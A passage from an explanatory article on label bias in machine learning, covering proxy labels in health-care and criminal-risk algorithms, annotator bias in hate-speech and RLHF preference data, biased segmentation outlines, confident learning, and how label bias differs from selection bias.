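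| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the label it was trained on, but the differences between them were modest. A developer who looked only at accuracy could have justified choosing any of the three. But the Black share of the highest-risk group was nearly twice as high when the label was chronic conditions as when it was total costs.

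*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compares labels using a metric of how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed between Black and white patients by 0.47 when the label was total costs, but the difference was not distinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the racial differences remained significant.

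Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled in the program. They would have made up 18.3 percent if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random, and 29.2 percent if the patients with the worst predicted health had been enrolled.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result, so the bias was not limited to one hospital. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new label reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions, with the same patients, features and training process.

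### Comparing groups on a second measure

The study's method applies to any label that has a plausible alternative. An auditor takes people from different groups with the same value of the first measure, such as predicted cost, and compares them on a second measure that is closer to the intended outcome, such as health. In symbols, with *r* for the first measure and *h* for the second, the auditor checks whether

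E[*h* | *r*, group A] = E[*h* | *r*, group B]

Random error can also produce a gap in this comparison when the groups' base rates differ, so a gap alone does not prove label bias. Suppose that 20 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B are ill, and that in both groups 80 percent of ill people and 20 percent of healthy people have high costs. Cost then measures illness equally well in both groups, but among people with high costs, 50 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B are ill.

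The auditor can deal with this by also comparing costs among equally ill people. In the example, 80 percent of ill people in each group have high costs, so the apparent bias disappears. In the hospital data, it remained. If random error had been the only problem, Black patients, who were sicker on average, should have cost at least as much as white patients with the same number of recorded conditions, but they cost less.

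The second measure can also have label bias. A chronic condition is recorded only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so people with less access to care will have fewer on record. Here, this probably strengthens the finding, because missed diagnoses among Black patients would make the measured gap in health smaller than the real one. The blood pressure readings and laboratory results do not depend on a diagnosis, but patients still have to see someone to get them.

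### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Courts have no equivalent of a blood test for crime, so the tools that predict reoffending use rearrest or reconviction as the label.

The best evidence about how arrests differ from offending combines police records with surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, studied sex offenses, robberies and assaults in the United States. They treated the chance that an offense leads to arrest as the product of two probabilities:

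P(arrest) = P(police learn of the offense) × P(arrest | police learn of the offense)

They estimated the first from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which includes crimes that victims never reported, and the second from police records for 2006 to 2015. On average, police learned of about half of violent offenses, and one in five led to an arrest.

Victims reported crimes by Black offenders slightly more often than crimes by white offenders, but the police made arrests less often for the crimes by Black offenders. Most of the racial differences were small once Fogliato and colleagues accounted for the characteristics of the crimes. Robbery was an exception, as white offenders appeared more likely to be arrested. The estimates depend on the assumption that similar crimes are equally likely to reach the police in both sources, because nobody can link survey answers to police files.

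Some earlier studies found that the police were more likely to make an arrest when the offender was Black, while several analyses of national police records found the opposite for robbery and assault. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), which used police records from 16 states, showed that the choice of statistical model can change the size and even the direction of the estimated disparity.

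Evidence of label bias is much stronger for drug offenses. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. A study in Seattle found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Arrests for lesser offenses outnumber those for violence, so a label that counts any arrest may be far more biased than one that counts only arrests for violent offenses.

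Arrest labels would miss many offenders even if every offense were equally likely to lead to arrest. If each offense had an independent one-in-five chance of leading to arrest, a person who committed one offense would have an 80 percent chance of never being arrested, and a person who committed five would have a 33 percent chance. The label would therefore miss occasional offenders more often than frequent ones.

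Some outcomes depend less on policing. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, places more confidence in studies of whether people appear in court or comply with parole conditions. But a judge who wants to know whether a defendant is dangerous learns little from a forecast of missed court dates.

### How much label bias would overturn a finding

When label bias can't be measured, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much of it would be enough to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies this method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants' risk of rearrest.

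In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS made different mistakes for Black and white defendants. It had rated Black defendants high-risk more often among people who were not rearrested, and white defendants low-risk more often among people who were. Critics of the report, who also relied on arrests, answered that the scores were calibrated and that unequal error rates are unavoidable when one group has a higher rearrest rate.

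Fogliato and colleagues supposed that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught, and let *α* be the share of all white defendants who did so. To simplify the analysis, they assumed there were no false arrests and the records for Black defendants were complete, so *α* can stand for the additional hidden offending among white defendants.

The effect of a given *α* depends on how the tool rated these hidden reoffenders. Take 1,000 white defendants, with round figures close to those for COMPAS. The records show 400 reoffenders, and another 120 reoffended without arrest (*α* = 0.12).

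| | According to the records | If all 120 had low-risk ratings | If all 120 had high-risk ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders rated low-risk | 200 of 400 (50%) | 320 of 520 (62%) | 200 of 520 (38%) |
| Other defendants rated high-risk | 150 of 600 (25%) | 150 of 480 (31%) | 30 of 480 (6%) |

In the actual data, COMPAS gave low-risk ratings to 48 percent of the white defendants who were rearrested and high-risk ratings to 23 percent of those who were not. Hidden reoffending would narrow the racial gap in low-risk ratings among reoffenders only if more than 52 percent of the hidden reoffenders had high-risk ratings. It would narrow the gap in high-risk ratings among non-reoffenders only if fewer than 23 percent did. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one of the gaps that ProPublica reported must be wider when measured by offending than by arrest. This undermines the argument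 that the gaps merely reflect different base rates. An *α* of 0.12 would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal, and for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders, the gaps in error rates would then be wider than in the records.

The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is also fragile. With *α* at 0.07, the scores would fail one standard test of calibration however the tool had rated the hidden reoffenders. With *α* at 0.04, they would fail it for some distributions of the hidden reoffenders' scores. They would fail another test with as few as 20 hidden reoffenders if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10.

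Label bias can also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data and tested it on 55,031 offenders. It overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest relative to that of Black offenders. But if 6.9 percent of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated for reoffending. In that case, adjusting it to match arrests would have made it less accurate at predicting reoffending.

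These thresholds do not show how much offending is hidden. An analyst has to judge that from evidence such as the victim surveys, and a gap that seems unlikely for robbery might be plausible for drug offenses. The ranges can also be wide. With *α* at 0.12, the AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84, compared with about 0.69 when calculated from the records.

Additional assumptions can narrow the ranges, but the results then depend on those assumptions. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) repeats the COMPAS analysis with different assumptions about which labels can be wrong, and the possible values change greatly. Some error rates can be calculated exactly, regardless of the amount of label bias, if people of the same race who behave the same way are equally likely to be caught whatever their rating. That assumption is doubtful for any tool that uses past arrests, because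 someone the police have often caught may live where they are likely to be caught again.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that adding a feature can harm a model when the label is a proxy. Developers often include every available feature because they assume a useless one does no harm. The paper uses "label bias" for any systematic error in the label, whether or not it differs by group.

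Consider a simple model that predicts the proxy label *y* from features *x*, and a fuller model that also uses a feature *z*. Suppose that both predict *y* as well as their features allow, and let *ŷ* be the fuller model's prediction. The theorem compares their average squared errors for the intended outcome *u*:

error of fuller model − error of simple model = E[Var(*ŷ* | *x*)] − 2E[Cov(*ŷ*, *u* | *x*)]

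The first term on the right side of the equation measures how much *z* spreads out the predictions for people with the same *x*. It is never negative, so it can only count against the model that uses *z*. The covariance term shows whether the spread follows the intended outcome. If people with higher predictions are no more likely to have that outcome than others with the same *x*, using *z* only adds error.

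A simpler rule holds when *z* enters the prediction linearly. The model predicts the intended outcome better without the feature if, among people with the same *x*, the feature is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the intended outcome, or the reverse. The same is true if the feature affects the prediction but is uncorrelated with the intended outcome. The equation also implies that a feature can do harm when both correlations have the same sign. A feature that is positively correlated with the proxy does harm whenever its average covariance with the intended outcome is less than half its covariance with the proxy.

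Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain the rule with two people who have the same arrest record but live in differently policed neighborhoods. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people in both areas commit an average of six offenses a year, and the best forecast for each person is halfway between that average and the person's own past yearly rate.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
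|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Share of offenses that lead to arrest | 50% | 20% |
| Likely offenses last year | 4 | 10 |
| Expected offenses next year | 5 | 8 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A model that uses neighborhood as an input will correctly predict more arrests for the person in the heavily policed area. If its predictions are used to forecast crime, they rank the two people in the wrong order. A model that uses only their arrest records will give both the same score, which is also inaccurate but less so. Past arrests are a collider here, like the decision to test in the ECG study, because both offending and policing cause them. Among people with equal records, those in more heavily policed areas therefore tend to offend less.

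If people in the heavily policed area actually offend much more, the neighborhood becomes useful again for predicting behavior. In simulated data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that adding the neighborhood improved predictions of arrest across the range they tried. It made predictions of behavior worse only when neighborhood and behavior were weakly related. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies the same reasoning to COMPAS's use of rearrest as a label.

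**Criminal risk.** The first of two case studies used 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The fuller model also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with disproportionately many arrests. The rearrest data were real, but the researchers had to simulate offending, using a number *ρ* to set the relationship between district and offending among people of the same age and arrest record. When *ρ* was negative, the simple model had the higher AUC for offending. When *ρ* was sufficiently positive, the fuller model did. Which model better predicts offending therefore depends on *ρ*, and the case study cannot determine its value in that county.

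**Health care.** The other case study did not need a simulated outcome, because the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released include both cost and health. (To protect patients, the released records are synthetic, with statistical patterns close to those of the originals.) The study compared two models that predicted future cost. The fuller model used 150 features, and the simple one used 128, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. The study tested how well each model found patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every program size, the simple model found more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients.

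Removing features helped here because the label was wrong, and with a health label there might be no reason to remove them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that if the label differs from the intended outcome only by independent random noise, additional features do not make an ideal model worse. Their rule is hard to apply because one of its two correlations involves the intended outcome, which the developer usually cannot see. They suggest measuring the intended outcome for a small sample, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to show which features help.

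### When nobody can observe or agree on the intended outcome

All of this assumes that there is a correct outcome to compare the label with. A critic can object that no one has a complete record of crime, and that people disagree about what makes a good employee or a needy patient. If so, someone who calls a label biased may only be saying that they prefer a different one.

An auditor does not always need the true outcome, because several imperfect measures can be informative if they have different faults. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one proxy and testing it on others that experts consider reasonable, much as the health study tested a model that predicted cost on chronic conditions. This fails if all the proxies share a fault. Rearrest and reconviction, for example, both depend on the police having caught someone. Sensitivity analysis is still possible in such cases,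 but it gives a range of conclusions instead of one.

Jacobs and Wallach accept that people disagree about what many constructs mean, and they ask developers to state which meaning they have chosen. People can then separate a dispute about values, such as what a care program is for, from a dispute about measurement, such as whether cost measures the intended outcome. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of expert recommendations, similarly calls for documenting who chose each label and how they produced it, with a warning where the label is a proxy.

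Whether a label is biased depends on the algorithm's purpose. If a health system wanted only to find its most expensive patients, cost would be the intended outcome and the label would have no bias. But the stated goal of the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was to identify patients with complex health needs. Even a program that aimed to save money would have had reason to choose another label, since care management mainly prevents medical crises and tends to increase spending on primary care. Avoidable cost would have suited that aim better than total cost, and it would also have put more Black patients in the highest-risk group.

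## Labels assigned by human annotators and by other models

Some labels come from records kept for other purposes, such as arrests and medical costs, but many are judgments that annotators make specifically for a dataset. Annotators mark offensive posts, outline tumors on scans or choose the better of two chatbot answers. These labels have label bias if annotators misjudge some groups more than others, and the way developers collect and combine the judgments can make the bias worse.

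### Turning several judgments into one label

A developer who wants annotators to label offensive posts can write prescriptive or descriptive guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, every annotator applies the same definition of "offensive", while under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, considers a single final label appropriate for the prescriptive kind but counterproductive for the descriptive kind, which aims to capture a range of views.

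Most developers produce a single label anyway. In the survey, 48 datasets used a simple majority vote, 27 brought in additional annotators, and nine discarded items on which annotators disagreed. More than half of the datasets (78) did not report annotators' demographics.

Majority voting reduces occasional errors but can widen the gap in error rates between groups. Suppose each annotator wrongly labels a harmless post offensive 10 percent of the time, or 40 percent of the time if it is in a dialect they don't know. With three independent votes, the majority is wrong about 2.8 percent of the other posts and 35.2 percent of those in the dialect. Voting therefore raises the error rate for posts in the dialect from four times the rate for other posts to more than 12 times.

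Adding annotators can make majority-vote labels less accurate. If a fifth of annotators know a dialect and always label it correctly, while the rest always label it incorrectly, the majority will be correct about 10 percent of the time with three randomly chosen annotators but only 6 percent with five.

### Agreement statistics

Developers often check labels by measuring how much annotators agree. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, allows for agreement by chance:

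*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each used every label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels to items at random. The table shows how two annotators labeled 100 posts.

| | Annotator 2: offensive | Annotator 2: not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: offensive | 35 | 5 |
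| Annotator 1: not offensive | 5 | 55 |

They agree on 90 posts, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each calls 40 percent of the posts offensive, so *p*ₑ is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and kappa is 0.38/0.48 = 0.79.

Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two annotators, missing answers and ordered scales. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Of the 200 labels in the example, 80 are "offensive" and 120 are not, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 80 × 120/(200 × 199) = 0.48. Alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.48, which is also 0.79.

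Neither figure rules out a shared bias, though both would usually count as good. Suppose that half of the posts are in a dialect that neither annotator knows, and that only 20 posts, ten in each half, are offensive. Both annotators flag all 20, but both also flag 15 harmless posts in the dialect. Kappa is still 0.79, because it depends only on whether they agree. If an annotator who made no mistakes replaced the second one, kappa would fall to 0.55, and a developer who took the drop as a sign of poor work might dismiss the only accurate annotator.

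### Dialect and attitudes in hate-speech data

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labeled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

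They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that the annotators had not labeled offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46 percent of those in African American English and 9 percent of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher for African American English, at 94.3 percent compared with 87.5 percent. Annotators had labeled the great majority of the African American English tweets offensive, so a classifier could match most of their labels by usually predicting "offensive."

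The correlations alone do not prove that the annotators were wrong, because the smaller collection came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, which may have found different kinds of tweets in each dialect. An experiment with 1,351 tweets gave more direct evidence. Separate groups of workers judged the same tweets with no added information, with the likely dialect, or with a prompt to consider the author's likely race. Workers given no added information answered that a tweet in African American English could offend someone 42.5 percent of the time. The share fell to 33.1 percent with the dialect information and 30.1 percent with the race prompt.

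The instructions affected the labels, but the experiment could not show which answers were right. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. For political conservatism the correlation was −0.44. Annotators' race made less difference. On a five-point scale, Black annotators gave these posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 and white annotators 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

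More conservative annotators also tended to rate African American English as more toxic. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and racist beliefs were again linked to lower toxicity ratings for anti-Black posts. A developer who balances annotators by race alone could therefore still get labels that depend heavily on which members of each race took part.

### Preference data for language models

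Developers of language models ask annotators to rate or compare a model's answers. They often use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Developers may disclose little about these annotators. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, found that Google, in its report on the first Gemini models, mentioned considering diversity for certain data projects but did not make clear whether those projects included preference data.

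Annotators' identities can also affect how they rate a model's answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts related to gender. In their regression, men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's.

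However, annotators disagreed within each group that Ali and colleagues compared, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44. The effects of annotator identity also depend on the task, according to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Translating the texts into African American English with automatic rules made all 17 models less accurate at picking the preferred answer, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

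The evidence that reward models give lower scores to African American English itself is mixed. All 17 models scored the original answers higher than the automatic translations, but the translations may have sounded unnatural. When Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, nine models scored African American English higher, six scored white mainstream English higher, and two showed no significant difference. These tests also cannot separate the influence of annotators from that of the text the models were first trained on.

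### Disagreement as error or information

Majority voting treats the outvoted answers as mistakes. Many researchers object that people can reasonably disagree about what is offensive or helpful, so a single label discards information about whom a text would hurt. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that how a developer should handle disagreement depends on why they consult annotators.

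| Annotators' role | Is agreement a good sign? | How to combine their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the developer's own judgment to more cases | Yes | A single label is often appropriate |
| Give evidence about a fact | Yes | A majority vote may be defensible |
| Give evidence about a community's standards | Not necessarily | Keep the share of people who gave each answer |
| Decide, as representatives of the public, how a system should behave | Not necessarily | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

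According to Coyne, a company that wants annotators to apply its content policy can overrule them when they misread it. If the company instead claims that its labels show what the public finds offensive, it needs a representative sample of the public, and low agreement among annotators may accurately reflect public disagreement.

Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings but handled disagreement between raters in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.158 for majority voting and 0.039 for using only answers on which all raters agreed. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information.

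Part of the advantage may come from the amount of data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 different answers to label. Averaging the ratings, which also leaves one label per answer, worked almost as well as keeping them all, with a reduction of 0.229. This suggests that the strength of people's views was useful, but not that a model needs data on who held them. Lower toxicity also does not show that a model represents the raters' views more accurately.

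Labels can also disagree because an annotator is inconsistent, rather than because of a simple mistake or a settled difference in values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, but rated a reworded version at 0. In one of the two datasets the researchers studied, the same annotator's scores for similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 36 percent of pairs.

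Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. These annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, so removing them made the labels stricter. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

Annotators can be consistent without being accurate, though. Someone who rates almost everything at 100 will rarely contradict themselves, so part of the link between consistency and strictness could come from people who hardly read the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that repeating questions cannot identify annotators who consistently interpret "helpful" in different ways. Repeating some items helps developers separate stable answers from unstable ones, but they must still decide whose stable views the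 label should represent.

### Outlines that are too small for one group

To label a medical image for segmentation, an annotator draws around a tumor or a skin lesion, and every pixel inside the outline gets a positive label. Lesions can have less contrast with darker skin, and an annotator who is unsure of the edge may draw too tightly. A model trained on these outlines will learn to underestimate the size of lesions on dark skin.

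Testing the model against the same kind of outlines can hide the error. A common measure, intersection over union (IoU), compares two outlines by dividing the number of pixels inside both by the number inside at least one. If the annotator outlined only 80 pixels of a 100-pixel lesion, a model that copies the annotator gets a perfect IoU of 1, while a model that finds the whole lesion gets 0.8.

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 30,000 images of faces, treating the original outlines as correct. They shrank the outlines for some of the women, trained models on the altered data and calculated how much lower the IoU was for women than for men.

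| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured with the altered outlines | Gap measured with the original outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

Between the two rows, the true gap tripled while the apparent gap narrowed. This is probably because the models learned to copy the shrunken outlines more closely as these became more common, so more of their errors counted as correct. Adjusting a model to close the apparent gap could therefore widen the true one.

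Parikh and colleagues also looked at a collection of skin images with unaltered labels. The average outlined area, on a normalized scale, fell from 0.418 for the lightest skin to 0.037 for the darkest. But the darkest group had only 23 training images, and each image had only one outline, so we cannot tell from the data whether the lesions were smaller or the annotators drew more tightly.

### Labels produced by models

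Developers increasingly use models to label data. For example, a tool may propose an outline that a person then corrects, or a language model may grade other models' answers. If the same model supplies both the training and test labels, its errors appear in both.

Suppose each of two groups has 100 people with an illness, and a labeling model finds 90 of them in group A but only 70 in group B. If these labels are used to test new models, a model that copies them perfectly looks faultless. A better model that finds 95 in each group looks worse, because at least 25 of its correct findings in group B and at least five in group A count as false alarms. The better model would also appear biased against group B, because it would seem to flag too many healthy people there.

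High agreement does not rule out bias, since a labeling model can make the same mistake every time. Comparing its labels with human judgments is more informative, but only if developers do this for each group. Ali and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to score their models' answers and found that it agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. An overall figure like this could hide errors that fall mostly on one group or dialect.

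Some methods for cleaning data also depend on models. In *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) use a pretrained model instead of a set of clean labels to decide which examples to train on. They warn that the model can pass on its own label bias, and they add a correction that uses labels from the other group.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced a widely used method for finding wrong labels without knowing any of the correct ones. The method looks for examples where a model's prediction strongly contradicts the recorded label. The following invented data describe ten skin images, five with each label.

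| Recorded label | Predicted probability of that label for each image | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Benign | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.74 |

The method works as follows:

1. Divide the data into several parts. Predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no prediction comes from a model that has already seen the label in question.
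2. For each label, average the predicted probabilities among the images that have it. These averages, 0.64 for malignant and 0.74 for benign, become the thresholds. Separate thresholds allow for a model that is generally more confident about one label than the other.
3. Assign each image to the label whose threshold its predicted probability reaches. If it reaches both, choose the more probable label. If it reaches neither, leave the image out of the count.
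4. Count the images for each combination of recorded and assigned label. The last image in the malignant row has a 0.9 probability of being benign, so it is a suspected error. So is the last image in the benign row, which has a 0.7 probability of being malignant. The image with a probability of 0.5 reaches neither threshold.
5. Scale the counts to the number of recorded labels. Of the four malignant labels that the method could assign, one is suspect, which scales to 1.25 out of five. With one suspect benign label, the estimated error rate is 2.25 out of ten, or 22.5 percent.
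6. Remove the suspected errors and train a new model, giving more weight to the remaining examples to make up for the missing ones.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds every error even if the predicted probabilities are somewhat wrong. One condition, which label bias violates by definition, is that the chance of an error depends only on the true label. Annotators may confuse malignant lesions with benign ones, for example, but must do so equally often for every group.

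Suppose the thresholds stay the same and the data also includes 40 malignant lesions from group B that the model cannot tell apart but can distinguish from all other lesions. If annotators wrongly label four of them benign, the model learns a 0.9 probability of malignancy for all 40, and the method correctly flags the four errors. If annotators mislabel 30, the model learns a 0.75 probability that such lesions are benign, so the method flags the ten correct labels as errors and keeps the 30 wrong ones. If annotators mislabel all 40, the method flags none of them.

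The method can work better if the model cannot distinguish the groups, because correct labels from group A then influence the predictions for group B. But medical images often contain signs of group membership, such as skin tone.

Parikh and colleagues adapted confident learning to segmentation by treating each pixel as an example. In the face images, the suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1 percent with the original outlines to 9.3 percent when a quarter of their outlines were too small and 15.0 percent when half were. The rate for men stayed near 3 percent. The method also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small. It worked less well when all of the women's outlines were too small, flagging 26.9 million pixels as missing, compared with 86.4 million when half were.

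On a separate set of real skin images, the suspected error rate was 27.2 percent for darker skin and 13.9 percent for lighter skin before the researchers changed any labels. The gap could reflect label bias, but Parikh and colleagues caution that some images may be harder for the model.

They also tried to correct the bias by training a model to recognize each group's style of outline and then draw everyone in the style of the group with better labels. With all of the women's outlines shrunk, this reduced the true gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points when the researchers told the model to use the men's outlines as the standard. When the model had to choose the standard itself, the gap was still 16.1 points.

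## Whether the data alone can show which bias produced it

Suppose an employer wants a model that finds qualified people among everyone looking for work in a city. The training data cover 100 people from each of two groups, and assessors marked 50 people in group A and 40 in group B as qualified. Group A's records are complete and correct. Group B's figures could have arisen in at least three ways.

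| History | Qualified people in group B | Why the data show 40 of 100 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | 40 of 100 (40%) | Unjustly poor schools left fewer people qualified, and the assessors recorded this correctly | Training, wider recruitment or a different use of the predictions |
| Label bias | 50 of 100 (50%) | Assessors wrongly failed 10 qualified people, a fifth of the total | Reassess the 60 people marked unqualified |
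| Selection bias | 60 of 120 (50%) | 20 qualified people, a third of the total, never applied | Find the missing people, or give more weight to the 40 who applied |

Qualified people might not apply because they expect to be rejected. *The Fragility of Fairness* gives the example of a firm that women know not to apply to. The firm's hiring can look fair when compared with its pool of applicants.

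All three histories leave 40 positive and 60 negative labels, but a correction that suits one can introduce errors if another is true. Counting each person in group B with a positive label as 1.5 people would raise the group's rate to 60 of 120, or 50 percent. This is the right correction if a third of the qualified people are missing. If assessors wrongly failed ten people instead, the overall rate would be right, but those ten would keep their negative labels and a model would still learn to reject people like them. If the records are accurate, the true rate is 40 percent and the weights would overstate it.

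*Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) found a similar ambiguity in experiments with algorithms that detect unusual cases, or outliers. Removing some of one group's true outliers from the data had much the same effect on the results as giving that group a lower rate of outliers to begin with.

Fairness metrics do not settle which bias produced the data. Hinnefeld and colleagues call choosing a metric a chicken-and-egg problem, because the right metric depends on the type of bias, but identifying the type requires a way to measure bias. When the true rates differed between groups, adding label bias hardly changed most of the metrics they tested.

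### A fair world and a distorted record

*How to Be Fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) models the problem mathematically as a fair world, which nobody can observe, and a biasing process that distorts it into the distribution from which the dataset comes. An analyst has to make assumptions about both the fair world and the biasing process.

They consider two kinds of fair world. In one, the groups have equal rates of positive labels overall. In the other, people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group, but the groups' overall rates can differ because their features do. (Favier and colleagues call this second assumption "We're All Equal", a name that Friedler and colleagues use for a different one.)

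Label bias changes some people's labels, and selection bias removes some people from the data. Favier and colleagues assume that a person's chance of being mislabeled or removed depends only on their group and true label.

For people in one group with features *x*, let *p* be the true probability of a positive label and *q* the probability in the dataset. If the dataset gives a negative label to a share *m* of the group's true positives and a positive label to a share *f* of its true negatives, then:

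*q* = (1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*p*

Since *m* and *f* are the same for everyone in the group, label bias changes the probabilities linearly.

For selection bias, let *k*₊ and *k*₋ be the shares of the group's true positives and true negatives who enter the dataset. Among people with features *x*, the dataset then has *k*₊*p* positives for every *k*₋(1 − *p*) negatives, so:

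*q*/(1 − *q*) = (*k*₊/*k*₋) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Selection bias therefore multiplies the odds by a constant.

In the employer's data, label bias would mean *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0, so *q* = 0.8*p*. Selection bias would mean that the data include two-thirds of the qualified people and all of the unqualified people, so the constant is 2/3. Among 100 people in group B whose features give them a 0.9 probability of being qualified, 90 would be qualified. With label bias, 72 of those 90 would keep a positive label, so the share of positive labels among all 100 would be 0.72. With selection bias, 60 qualified and 10 unqualified people would remain, so the share would be 60/70, or 0.857.

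| True probability | With label bias | With selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.857 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.069 |

The two kinds of bias have the same effect on a true probability of 0.5 but different effects on other probabilities. This label bias keeps every probability at or below 0.8, while selection bias leaves a probability of 1 unchanged. An auditor who knew the true probabilities could easily tell the two biases apart, but the auditor sees only the distorted ones, and 0.72 and 0.08 could also be the true probabilities in an unequal world.

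### What an auditor can test

An auditor can assume what a fair world would look like, then check whether a given type of bias could have turned it into the observed data. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with two invented datasets of job candidates. The table shows how many candidates with each degree have a positive label.

| Degree | Dataset 1: men | Dataset 1: women | Dataset 2: men | Dataset 2: women |
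|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) | 50 of 90 (56%) | 40 of 90 (44%) |

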